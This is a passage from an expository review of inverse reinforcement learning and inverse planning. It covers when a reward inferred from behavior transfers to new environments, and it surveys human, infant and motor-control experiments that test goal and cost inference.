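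They replace the yes-or-no rank condition with an angle. Each environment has a set of changes to the reward that make no difference to behavior there, and the angle $\theta$ measures how far apart the sets for two environments lie, setting aside the added constants they always share. If the recorded agents come within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible total under the inferred reward, then in any new environment the inferred reward leads to a policy within

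$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

of the best possible total under the true reward. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the planner and the allowed rewards.

The constants can be very large. For the soft-optimal planner, the bound contains a factor of $e^{2R\beta/(1-\gamma)}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With $R = 1$ and the junction's values of $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 5$, this factor is $e^{100}$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe a worst case. I take the theorem as a guide to which pairs of environments are useful, since no experimenter will collect enough data for its guarantee to be informative.

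Their simulation is consistent with that reading. Agents crossed a grid in wind of varying strength from one of two directions. Stronger wind made the two environments differ more, and the inferred reward then performed better under wind from a third direction and on a grid where the actions had been swapped.

They also prove that a reward inferred from a single environment transfers approximately to new dynamics that are close to the old ones, with an error that grows with the largest angle between the two. This supplies part of the analysis that Skalse and Abate left open. But a fitted policy also tends to do well when the dynamics barely change, as it did on the slippery floor.

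### Choosing which environments to film

If environments differ so much in what they reveal about a reward, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers a learner who can put the agent in any environment. The number of environments needed to infer a reward on $d$ states to within a tolerance of $\epsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments.

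Real experimenters have a limited stock of mazes. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose from a fixed list. It first cycles through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that it always picks the environment in which the agent's behavior would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After $n$ rounds of $m$ filmed runs each, the loss in a new environment $P$ is at most of the order of

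$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm} + g_\perp(P)\, B^2$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the listed environments can reveal, $d_\star$ is a related number that also accounts for noise, and $B$ limits the size of the reward. The first term shrinks as the runs accumulate. The second does not. It contains $g_\perp(P)$, which measures how much behavior in $P$ depends on parts of the reward that have no effect in any environment on the list. An experimenter who only ever varies the starting place can film for years without reducing it.

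Villin and colleagues ran simulations in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each method 100 runs, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 environments not used in training. In one condition, the ten training environments all differed from one another to about the same degree, and in the other, some were near-duplicates and some were outliers.

| Method | Worst loss (× 100), evenly different | Worst loss (× 100), unevenly different |
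|---|---|---|
| IRL, chosen environments, no initial cycle | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, chosen environments after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment only | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioral cloning, one environment only | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With a single training environment, the reward did worse than the cloned policy in both conditions. The theorems suggest this would happen, even though the method is meant to transfer to new environments. The choice of environments made a large difference only when they differed from one another by unequal amounts. The version without the initial cycle did best, although the proof covers only the version with it.

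In a second simulation, the learner chose among 100 small mazes with three goals. Without the initial cycle, it did as well after 20 runs as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. An agent that wanders at random in such a maze shows that none of the other squares attracts it, and a successful run to a goal would show this less clearly.

All of these agents were simulated and followed the soft-optimal planner exactly, with a $\beta$ that the learner knew. A learner observing an animal could not assume exact planning and would not know $\beta$.

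### Predicting without identifying the reward

Often the modeler needs only the right prediction, not the true reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues count a record as good enough for a purpose if all the rewards that fit it give the same result for whatever the modeler wants to compute. For prediction, all the rewards that fit the old behavior must imply the same new behavior.

Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this too. Records from two environments determine behavior in a third if and only if watching an agent in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. If the condition fails, some reward fits the records from both but gives the wrong policy in the third.

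This is useful because some rewards can't be identified. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments is enough to identify the reward if part of the state changes unaffected by the agent's actions or the rest of the state. For example, an animal may love sunshine, but we can't infer this from its choices because it can't affect the weather.

In one of their simulations, the wind on a grid changed direction at random. The behavior of four agents, each under a different mix of winds, was enough to predict the best policy under any other mix, although it did not identify the reward. Another simulation used a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the firm's reward. The firm's records at two levels of fluctuation were still enough to determine what it would do at a third level, fifteen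 times the larger of the two.

Economists ask the same question because they want to forecast the effect of a subsidy without knowing every payoff. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues show in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2021) that some such predictions can be determined from data even when the payoffs cannot. The algebra of shaping explains two cases, assuming a soft-optimal planner and unchanged dynamics.

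An inferred reward can predict behavior when the change is a bonus of known size. Adding a treat worth 0.5 to the empty arm raises the value of turning right by 0.45 under the food reward, the left-turn reward and the repetition reward, so all three predict 90.5% left turns.

The other case is the removal of an option. Suppose the record includes runs from the side chamber, 98.3% of which took the passage to the junction. Now the experimenter closes off the left turn, and the animal knows it. Under the food reward, the junction has become worthless, so the passage is no better than the dead end and the prediction is 50%. Under the repetition reward, the only turn left at the junction is the rare right turn, which costs 0.902. That makes the passage worth

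$$-0.003 + 0.9 \times (-0.902) = -0.815$$

and the dead end, which the animal rarely chose, is worth −0.815 as well. The prediction is again 50%. Even a reward for repeating old behavior correctly predicts that the animal will lose interest in the passage, because the planner works out the consequences of the missing turn. So an animal that gives up on the passage has shown that it plans ahead, but not what it wants.

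This holds only for a turn that the experimenter removes. If the turn remains available but leads somewhere new, the dynamics have changed and the rewards again make different predictions. Their predictions also differ if the food loses its value. Unlike a bonus of known size, the amount lost depends on which reward is assumed. A full animal loses 1 under the food reward and nothing under the left-turn reward.

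### What no environment can settle

So far the planner has been given. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They point out that an agent that maximizes a reward behaves exactly like one that minimizes its negative. Take an animal that hates food, with a reward of −1 for it, and always plans as badly as it can, with $\beta = -5$. Then

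$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-5) \times (-0.9)}} \approx 0.989$$

Reversing both signs leaves the product of $\beta$ and every action value unchanged, in any maze, on any floor and at any discount factor. No choice the animal makes can distinguish the two accounts. (In the two-state example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour the sign came out wrong for a different reason. The planner was fixed and the environments were uninformative, so a better environment would have corrected it.)

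Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule out the food-hating bungler, because the reversed account needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

Someone who only wants to predict behavior can ignore this problem, because both accounts make the same predictions. But it matters to someone who wants to give the animal what it wants, since that means giving it food under one account and taking food away under the other. To choose between them, the modeler needs an assumption about the planner, such as that animals are better than chance at getting what they want. Evolution makes this assumption reasonable, but it doesn't come from the choices themselves.

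### Which successes prove the most

Given a planner that pursues its reward, we can rank the kinds of change by what a successful prediction rules out. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. The evidence column gives the average shift per run in the log odds of the food reward over the fitted policy, assuming the food reward is correct and the animal knows of the change.

| Change | Food reward predicts | Evidence per run | What else makes the same prediction |
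|---|---|---|---|
| New starting place within the recorded maze | Same as the record | 0 | The fitted policy and every reward that fits the record |
| Slippery floor, one turn in five goes astray | 93.7% left | 0.06 | Almost anything, unless there are many runs |
| Left turn closed off, animal starts in the side chamber | 50% take the passage | 1.4 | Every reward that fits the record |
| Food loses its value | 50% left | 1.6 | A habit of approaching the smell of food when hungry |
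| Arms swapped | 1.1% left | 4.4 | A habit of following the smell of food |
| Floor carries the animal into the opposite arm four times in five | 6.3% left | 4.0 | A reward for something else in the food arm, such as warmth |

The reversed floor ranks above the swap because an animal that only follows its nose would fail there, as the mouse did on the ice. This holds even though each run on the reversed floor counts for slightly less.

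The position of the fourth row is debatable. Devaluing the food is the only change in the table that tests whether the animal wants the food or something else in that arm, so an experimenter who has succeeded with the reversed floor would still learn something from feeding the animal first.

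## Do people use inferred goals to predict others in new situations?

Many rewards fit the same record of behavior, yet people watching someone usually have a firm idea of what that person will do next. If a colleague walks to the coffee machine every morning and one day finds the corridor closed, we expect her to take another route. According to the theory of inverse planning, we form such expectations using a rough mental model of how people plan and beliefs about which goals are likely.

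### Running a planner backwards

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, express the theory with Bayes' rule. Let $g$ be a goal, $a$ the actions the observer has seen, and $w$ the environment. Then

$$P(g \mid a, w) \propto P(a \mid g, w)\, P(g \mid w)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability of the observed actions if the agent had goal $g$. It comes from the planner, and Baker and colleagues calculate it with softmax choice. The second factor is the prior, the probability the observer gave to that goal before seeing any actions. The sign $\propto$ means that the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1 over all the goals.

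To predict, the observer works out what the agent would do under each goal and averages the answers, giving more weight to the more probable goals. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, an earlier paper, give the version for a new environment $w'$:

$$P(a' \mid a, w, w') = \sum_g P(a' \mid g, w')\, P(g \mid a, w)$$

The observer keeps the opinion about the goal that was formed in the old environment and runs the planner again in the new one.

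At the T-junction, suppose an observer thinks that an animal is nine times as likely to want food as to like turning left. A thousand runs in the original maze don't change this, because both goals predict 98.9% left turns. After the swap, the observer expects left turns with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.011 + 0.1 \times 0.989 \approx 0.109$$

The 90% probability of the food goal depends almost entirely on the prior. A single right turn in the swapped maze then raises it to 99.9%.

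The mazes in Baker and colleagues' experiments allow far fewer goals. The agent loses 1 unit of reward for every step (about 1.4 for a diagonal one) until it reaches its goal, and nothing afterwards. All the candidate goals are places, with or without a detour, so a preference for left turns has a prior probability of zero. The agent also sees the whole maze, so its beliefs are not in question. With these restrictions, a few paths can be enough to narrow the candidates to one.

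### A new starting place

In the earlier paper, 16 observers watched a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese in a box with one internal wall. The experimenters told them that the mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path. In one condition, all four runs fitted this description. In the other, the mouse always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. After each run, the observers saw two paths from a starting place the mouse had not used before, one direct and one through the spot, and rated which one the mouse was more likely to take.

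The first run was the same in both conditions, and after it both groups leaned towards the direct path. The group that then saw detours became more confident of the indirect path with every run. Bayes' rule produces this kind of gradual change. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that the mouse is 20 times as likely to want only cheese as to want to visit the spot on the way, and that each run is three times as probable if the mouse wants to visit the spot. The probability that it wants to visit the spot is then 13% after one run, 31% after two, 57% after three and 80% after four.

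Baker and colleagues made a more demanding version of this test the third experiment of their 2009 paper. They told 23 participants that they would watch intelligent aliens moving about in their natural environment. Each alien was a moving dot on a grid of 17 by 8 squares, with one visible goal. The design varied three things, with two options each:

- whether the alien took direct or indirect paths,
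- whether a wall stood in the environment,
- whether the possible subgoal, a square that the alien might want to visit on the way, lay near the final goal or far from it.

This gave eight conditions. In each, participants saw four paths, one after another, that had varying starting points but always ended at the same goal. After each path, they compared two possible routes from another starting point, one direct and one through the subgoal, on a scale from 1 to 9. All earlier paths stayed on the screen.

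Participants expected the detour when the alien had taken indirect paths, with or without a wall. When it had taken direct paths around a wall, they expected it to go straight to the goal from the new starting place. Those direct paths also all passed through one common square, so if participants had merely expected the alien to return to a familiar spot, they would have predicted the detour here too. They apparently reasoned that the alien had gone through that square only because the wall forced it to.

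Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models of how people judge goals. The table gives each model's cross-validated correlation with people's judgments in all three experiments. The first two experiments had 16 participants each, who judged which of three marked goals an alien was heading for, either during the movement or in hindsight.

| Model | Current goal | Goal in hindsight | Path from a new start |
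|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heuristic: the goal is whatever the agent last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The single-goal model failed in the third experiment because it always predicted the direct path. The changing-goal model and the heuristic can't predict future paths on their own, so Baker and colleagues extended both, and each extended version reached 0.54. They did poorly because they treated a detour as a change of goal and then predicted more changes.

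The heuristic did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, which shows that ordinary movements rarely reveal whether an observer is thinking about plans. Their predictions differed when the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it. The heuristic rated goals A and B about equally likely because the alien's latest steps could have led to either. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien that wanted B would have gone through the gap.

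The model that best matched people's judgments in the third experiment was not the one that did so in the first two, which looks like picking a reward after seeing the behavior. Baker and colleagues reply that the paths in the experiments were best explained by different kinds of goals. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments also made the displayed paths most probable. Baker and colleagues propose that participants worked out which kind of goal suited the aliens they were watching. This defense is reasonable, but it came after the results and needs a test with new paths.

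The third experiment changed only the starting place, not the maze or the goal. By the theorem on starting states, an observer who already knew an agent's policy in every square would learn nothing more about its reward from a new starting place. Participants had seen at most four paths, so they had to extrapolate beyond what they had seen. But none of the four models was a fitted policy, and an observer who filled in the policy for the missing squares in some other way might make similar predictions.

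### When an obstacle appears or disappears

Since the 1990s, researchers have changed the layout in experiments with infants. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995) used habituation, in which infants see an event repeatedly until they lose interest. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect. One group watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object, and a second group watched the same jumps with no obstacle. Both groups then saw the circle with a clear path to the object, and it either jumped as before or went straight.

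Someone who copies the old behavior into the new layout should expect the jump, while someone who infers a goal should expect the straight path. The infants who had seen the obstacle looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times. The other group looked equally long at both, since they had no evidence that the circle was trying to get anywhere efficiently.

The earlier model by Baker and colleagues reproduces this pattern in a simulation with slightly different displays. If the circle has only jumped over obstacles, a wish to reach the object explains all its movements, and the straight path becomes much more probable than the curved one. If it has jumped with nothing in its way, the model gives weight to a more complicated goal that includes the curved route, and the two paths become about equally probable.

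*Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) lists several simpler explanations. Infants may have a rule that things go straight to their goals when nothing is in the way. They may learn during the experiment that this particular circle is efficient. Or they may learn that its jumps are just high enough to clear the barrier, which is a policy with barrier height as part of the state.

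Liu and Spelke ran three experiments with 20 six-month-olds each. In the first, a ball with a face jumped over barriers of three heights, always rising 3.5 units above the top. Then a much lower barrier appeared, and the ball cleared it with either a low jump the infants had never seen or a familiar high one. Both paths were curved, so the straight-line rule did not distinguish between them. The second experiment was identical except that all the barriers landed beyond the goal, where they blocked nothing. In the third, the ball first made these unnecessary jumps, and then a low barrier landed in its way for the first time.

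| What the infants first saw | Test | Looking time, high jump | Looking time, low jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps over barriers | New low barrier in the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| Jumps with the barriers out of the way | Low barrier out of the way | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| Jumps with the barriers out of the way | New low barrier in the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

The differences were statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second. The third experiment matters most, because the infants had no evidence that the ball was efficient and still expected a low jump. They don't seem to have relied on noticing that higher jumps went with higher barriers, which stood beyond the goal, because the infants in the second experiment saw the same jumps and weren't surprised by a high jump next to a low barrier.

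The samples are small, and the difference between the first two experiments was no longer significant (p = 0.08) once Liu and Spelke excluded one influential infant. They also point out that infants may care only about a path's length or indirectness, without any idea of effort.

A study of ten-month-olds tested whether infants can infer how much an agent wants something. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, assume that the utility of reaching a goal is its reward minus the cost of getting there:

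$$U = R - C$$

An animated character jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused a medium one. For another target, it jumped the medium barrier and refused a high one. If jumping the low, medium and high barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, a character that acts only when a target's value exceeds the effort must value the first target between 1 and 2 and the second between 2 and 3. The infants then saw both targets on level ground at equal distances, and the character approached one of them.

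The character had accepted and refused each target equally often, so an observer can't tell which one it valued more by counting choices and has to compare how much effort it was willing to make for each. Across three experiments with 80 infants, which used barriers, ramps and gaps, the infants looked for 27.0 seconds on average when the character chose the less valued target and 21.6 seconds when it chose the other. The gaps all took jumps of the same height and duration, so the infants can't have relied on height alone. Of the infant studies here, this one comes closest to testing whether people infer a reward in one environment and use it in another.

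### A predator on new maps

Looking times show which of two events surprises an infant more, but not what the infant predicts for each step. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) recorded adults' predictions for each step in an online game. They tested 510 participants in three experiments, 150 of them in the first.

Participants steered a robot over a grid of hexagonal cells to collect coins while a "blob monster" moved about and could catch and eat the robot. The monster wanted only one of three things: blue trees, red ground or the robot. The experimenters told participants this, but not which one it wanted. Each game had a new map, but the monster's preference stayed the same. Before each of the monster's turns, participants marked the cells they expected it to enter, and after each game they rated how much it liked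 each of the three things.

The maps made it hard to predict the monster's moves just from its direction or the ground under it. A monster that wanted trees might have to cross red cells and walk away from the trees to get around a wall. Participants still predicted its moves far better than chance, and they improved within games and from one game to the next. Nearly all (99.3%) also rated its preferences more accurately than someone who had learned nothing.

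Wise and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for the predictions. Their policy-learning models kept track of which of the six directions the monster tended to take, or simply assumed that it would repeat its last move. Their goal-inference model ran a planner on the current map, using the monster's preferences. Goal inference fitted participants' predictions significantly better than policy learning did. An exploratory analysis then combined the two,

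$$\pi = W\,\pi_{\text{goal}} + (1 - W)\,\pi_{\text{policy}}$$

where $\pi$ is the predicted preference for each direction and $W$ is the weight on goal inference. A mixture had the best fit on average, with a mean $W$ of 0.87. Goal inference on its own was the best model for more participants than any other.

The comparison gave goal inference an advantage, however. Unlike a full fitted policy, these policy learners used the same six numbers everywhere on the map, so they could not predict a monster that turns left at one wall and right at the next. The mean weight of 0.87 therefore shows that people do much more than extrapolate a direction, but not how goal inference would compare with a policy that took the monster's surroundings into account.

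Wise and colleagues also gave the goal-inference model the monster's true preferences, an advantage that participants lacked. The results show that people predict roughly as a planner with the right reward would, but they do not show how people found that reward.

A separate analysis of the ratings addressed this question. The best model calculated how the monster would move under each possible preference and gave more weight to preferences that made its actual moves probable, as in inverse planning. It predicted the ratings better than several simpler methods, including one that counted how often the monster walked over each feature. But its adjusted $R^2$, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that it explains, was only 0.09. The next best model scored −0.34, which is worse than guessing the average rating every time. No such model could explain all of the variation, because in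 some conditions participants all watched the same monster behavior and still gave different ratings. Even so, an $R^2$ of 0.09 is weak support for a particular account of how people infer preferences.

In the second experiment, 80 participants knew that the monster liked trees and had to decide where to send the robot. Each map had a rich cluster of coins and an area with fewer coins. On some maps the monster's route to the trees ran through the rich cluster, and on others it led away. Most participants entered the cluster when the route left it safe and stayed away when it didn't. Wise and colleagues simulated three planners for comparison:

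| How the planner treats the monster | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | Enters the cluster even when the monster is coming |
| Expects random moves | Avoids the cluster even when it is safe |
| Expects it to head for the trees | Neither |

The third planner fitted better than the first on the dangerous maps and better than the second on the safe ones. So people act on goal-based predictions as well as report them when asked.

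The third experiment, with 280 participants, compared people who knew the monster's preference with people who had to infer it. The two groups spent about the same amount of time among the rich coins. Wise and colleagues caution that the preference may have been too easy to infer for the comparison to show a difference.

### Copying choices or inferring goals

Copying someone requires no theory of what they want. It works well if the observer and the agent want the same things in the same place, but fails if their wants or surroundings differ. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, varied what the agent wanted. Their 43 participants first learned the food tastes of two agents, one similar to them and one different. They then watched the agents choose between slot machines that paid out food, but never saw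 which foods came out. On a third of the trials, participants chose a machine for themselves, and at the end they received a food from one of the machines they had picked.

Here the participant knows the reward and has to infer what each machine delivers, which is part of the environment. Bayes' rule works for this inference too. Participants can then choose by their own tastes, which amounts to planning again with new values for the outcomes.

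Copying the agent with different tastes would have led participants to the food they liked least, so Collette and colleagues let their imitation model reverse what it had copied. For almost every participant, it still did worse than the model that inferred what the machines contained. Participants chose their best machine about as often after watching either agent, but after watching the one with different tastes, they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often. Reversed copying should instead have led them to choose the best machine less often, the worst more often, and the middle one just as often.

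The brain scans suggest that participants kept the agent's tastes separate from their own. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, rose with a chosen machine's value to the agent, even when the agent's tastes differed from the participant's. But the machines stayed the same throughout, so the study did not test how people predict an agent in a new environment.

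Baker and colleagues' earlier paper describes an experiment showing that the reason for an action can affect whether infants copy it. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had an adult switch on a light box by pressing it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this while wrapped in a blanket and unable to use her hands, and others saw her do it with her hands free. A week later, most infants who had seen her hands free also used their foreheads, while most of the others used their hands. When nothing in the situation explained the odd method, the infants seem to have treated it as part of the goal. Participants treated the aliens' unexplained detours in much the same way.

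Adults also appear to move between copying others' choices and inferring their goals. According to Wise and colleagues, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2020) found that people flexibly combine the two strategies, and Wu, Vélez and Cushman (2021) found that people switch according to how well they expect each one to work. This fits the high weight on goal inference in the predator game, where the map changed with every game and the monster's direction was often misleading. People might well rely more on copying if the map never changed.

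### Agents with goals by design

In the maze, infant and predator studies, researchers decided in advance what the agent was after. Baker and colleagues drew the aliens' paths, and an animator made the ball jump. Participants predicted the monster correctly on new maps because it calculated the best route to the same favorite feature on every map. These experiments are evidence about observers, and their results would have been the same even if no living animal had a reward that carries over to new environments.

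Arguably, people wouldn't have such expectations, let alone at six months, unless others usually behaved as expected. That is some reason to think that goals carry over in everyday situations, such as a closed corridor. But a rule can be useful without accurately describing what produces the behavior. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility by comparing the assumption that others act rationally with people's intuitions about physics. Many people wrongly expect an object to keep moving in a curve when no force is acting on it, but they still manage in everyday life.

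They suggest measuring how observers themselves plan in a task and checking whether reversing those plans predicts how they interpret others. That would help show whether observers use their own planning to understand other people. To find out whether observers' predictions are right, an experimenter would have to film real people in one building, ask observers to predict their routes through another, and then have those people walk through it.

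## Do costs inferred from human movement predict movement when the task changes?

Movement researchers have run this kind of test on real people, with a model in place of the observer. They estimate the costs of a person's movements in one task, then use those costs to calculate how the person should move in another.

### From movements to costs

A hand can travel to a cup along infinitely many paths, but people reach in very similar ways. The usual explanation, optimal control, is that people make the movement with the lowest total cost. Researchers have proposed many costs, such as the energy spent or the jerkiness of the hand's path. Inverse optimal control infers the cost from recorded movements.

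Suppose a cursor sits 2.5 cm above a target, and a person gets a single push of size $u$, which lowers the cursor by $bu$ centimeters. The person dislikes both missing and pushing, so the cost is

$$J = (2.5 - bu)^2 + r u^2$$

where $r$ is the weight on effort. The cheapest push is $u = 2.5b/(b^2 + r)$. If $b = 1$ and the person always pushes by 2, stopping 0.5 cm short, then $r$ must be 0.25. Now make the cursor heavier, so that $b$ falls to 0.5. The cost predicts a harder push of 2.5, which leaves the cursor 1.25 cm short. A fitted policy that repeats the old push leaves it 1.5 cm short.

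Multiplying both terms of $J$ by ten wouldn't change the best push, so the method can only measure how much effort counts relative to the miss.

Real movements have many time steps and may have many costs. *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011) infers these costs with the same loop that most IRL methods use: guess the costs, plan movements that minimize them, and adjust the guess. This required solving roughly 10,000 movement problems for the study's 20 participants.

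### Steering past a cliff

Because a cost can be found to fit any movement, Berniker and colleagues changed the task and kept the inferred cost weights the same. Eight young adults held a handle that measured how hard they pushed or pulled. A cursor crossed a screen from left to right in about 1.7 seconds, and the force on the handle accelerated it up or down as if it were an 80 kg mass. The target was the middle of the screen's right edge. A direct hit earned 100 points, and the score fell with the square of the distance from the target.

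In the plain setting, nothing else acted on the cursor. In the cliff setting, the middle of the screen was the edge of a cliff. Whenever the cursor dropped below the edge, a force of 65 N pulled it further down, and the person had to work hard to recover. Two more settings combined the cliff with random jolts to the cursor, 60% larger in one setting than in the other. The scoring was the same in every setting.

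The cost function had seven weights:

$$J = \phi_1 y_T^2 + \phi_2 v_T^2 + \phi_3 F_T^2 + \sum_t \left( q_1 y_t^2 + q_2 v_t^2 + q_3 F_t^2 + r\,\dot F_t^2 \right)$$

Here $y$ is the cursor's height relative to the target, $v$ its vertical velocity, $F$ the force on the handle, $\dot F$ the rate at which that force changes, and $T$ the end of the trial. Berniker and colleagues set $\phi_1$, the weight on the final miss, to match the scoring rule, so the other weights measure effort in points. They estimated the remaining six weights for each person, plus a seventh parameter for the unsteadiness of the person's hand. They fitted these once, in the plain setting, using only the last 200 successful trials, by which time people's steering had become steady.

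Someone who moved exactly as intended could start above the edge of the cliff and glide to the target as before. But an unsteady hand might slip over the edge, so it is better to stay higher until the last moment.

The table gives averages over the eight people and over their eight models. For the last row, Berniker and colleagues compared each person with that person's model on the four measures above it, for a total of 32 tests per setting.

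| | Plain (fitted) | Cliff | Cliff, small jolts | Cliff, large jolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest height (cm): people / model | 2.6 / 2.6 | 2.6 / 3.1 | 7.0 / 8.9 | 10.0 / 11.7 |
| Average height (cm): people / model | 1.8 / 1.7 | 2.1 / 2.2 | 3.7 / 5.3 | 5.0 / 6.7 |
| Strongest upward force (N): people / model | 2.2 / 2.5 | 1.6 / 3.4 | 26.2 / 17.0 | 31.9 / 26.1 |
| Strongest downward force (N): people / model | 7.2 / 3.8 | 12.1 / 7.6 | 49.9 / 39.1 | 59.5 / 51.8 |
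| Correlation between people's and model's positions | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Tests on which person and model differed | 19 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 29 of 32 | 27 of 32 |

The models correctly predicted that people would keep farther from the edge and use more force as the task became more dangerous, but they got the amounts wrong. When there were jolts, people stayed closer to the edge and pushed harder than their models predicted. In every setting, every person differed significantly from their own model on at least one measure.

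### High correlations and failed tests

Correlation depends on the shapes of two paths but not on their scale. If the model's path were 30% farther from the edge than the person's at every moment, the correlation would be exactly 1. The cliff trials in the analysis also all began above the edge and ended near it, so most sensible paths would correlate well with one another. Forces can differ more than paths. When Berniker and colleagues correlated position and force together, the average correlation fell from 0.82 in the plain setting to 0.64 with large jolts.

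The tests in the last row of the table check whether two averages differ by more than chance would produce, and with enough trials they detect tiny differences. If each test compared about 150 of a person's trials with the 5,000 trials simulated for each setting, a difference of a sixth of the trial-to-trial standard deviation would be enough to fail. So the 27 failures out of 32 show that the models are not exactly right, but not that they are badly wrong. The averages are a better guide to the size of the errors. With large jolts, the models overestimated people's average height by a third and underestimated their strongest downward force by 13%.

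The 19 failures in the plain setting are a bigger problem for the experiment. The weights came from that setting, yet the models still underestimated the strongest downward force there by 47%. If a cost doesn't reproduce the behavior used to fit it, its errors in other settings may be the same errors. The number of failures did go up in the new settings, which suggests that something failed to carry over. But the relative error in the downward force shrank to 37% with the cliff, 22% with small jolts and 13% with large ones.

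### The missing policy

Berniker and colleagues did not test a fitted policy, so their results can't show whether the inferred cost predicted people's movements better than a policy would have. They could have fitted one to the same data by regressing the change in force on the cursor's height, its velocity and the current force, and then run it in the new settings.

Such a rule would probably have matched some of the trends. Jolts move the cursor whatever the person does, and a rule that sets force in proportion to distance produces more force when the distance is larger. Greater peak heights and stronger forces are therefore weak evidence that people recalculated anything.

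The average height is better evidence. Trials typically began about 2.5 cm above the edge, and the jolts pushed the cursor up as often as down. A rule carried over from the plain setting would have brought the cursor back towards the middle, but people's average height was 3.7 cm with small jolts and 5.0 cm with large ones. They first moved the cursor away from the edge and brought it down to the target only at the end. The cost predicts this path, at least qualitatively, and the old rule does not.

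It still doesn't show that people planned. Like the mouse on the new ice, they had time to form a new habit. They had 50 practice trials in each setting, and Berniker and colleagues left out at least the next 100 trials because people were still learning the task.

The experiment also included jolts without a cliff, to get people used to them, but the analysis excluded those trials. They would not have helped distinguish the cost from a policy, because both models would have predicted the same steering rule. When the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, as here, random jolts of any size do not change the best rule.

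### What the failure could mean

Berniker and colleagues leave open whether people have a constant sense of effort. They consider four explanations for the mismatch.

People may not yet have been moving optimally. The task sometimes required forces above 60 N, which is high for a study of this kind, and learning can continue after movements stop changing visibly. However, a preliminary study found that people settled into stable paths after about 100 trials. More practice would test this directly, because if people were still learning, the gap between their movements and their models' predictions should shrink without refitting.

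The cost may have the wrong form. It penalizes only squared terms, treats pushing and pulling alike, and has no terms for combinations, such as being near the edge while moving fast. It also leaves out the calories that muscles burn. This is the most likely explanation, because the same formula fit poorly in the plain setting, before anything had changed.

The models may also be missing people's attitudes to risk. They minimize the average cost, so they can't represent someone who seeks or avoids risk, and people did stay closer to the edge than their models. O'Brien and Ahmed (2015), in *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making*, asked people to choose between riskier and safer lotteries that they would play by reaching with an arm or leaning with the whole body, both at ground level and on a raised platform. The review *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls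 in aging* reports that people sought different amounts of risk in these two movements on the ground, but that the difference disappeared on a platform 0.8 m high. A weight for risk estimated from reaching on the ground would therefore mispredict leaning on the ground.

That also supports the third explanation, that people don't use a single cost. Refitting the weights in each setting could help distinguish this from a cost of the wrong form. If people switch costs, the refitted weights should differ between settings and fit each one well, whereas a cost of the wrong form should still fit poorly.

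Finally, people may not be minimizing any cost when they move. Some movement researchers take this kind of view, as in *Muscle coordination is habitual rather than optimal* (De Rugy, Loeb and Carroll, 2012). If they are right, a fitted policy should predict movement at least as well as the best cost does, which is another reason to include one.

Berniker and colleagues suggest ranking candidate costs with standard statistical criteria in future work and refining the best ones. They admit that this gives up the search for the true cost in favor of an increasingly precise description.

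### Mixtures of costs

Berret and colleagues asked whether people combine several costs in a single movement. They had people close their eyes and touch a vertical bar 2.5 m high wherever they liked, because many proposed costs predict nearly the same path when the hand reaches for a point. With the bar, the costs differ in where they predict the hand will land and how its path will curve.

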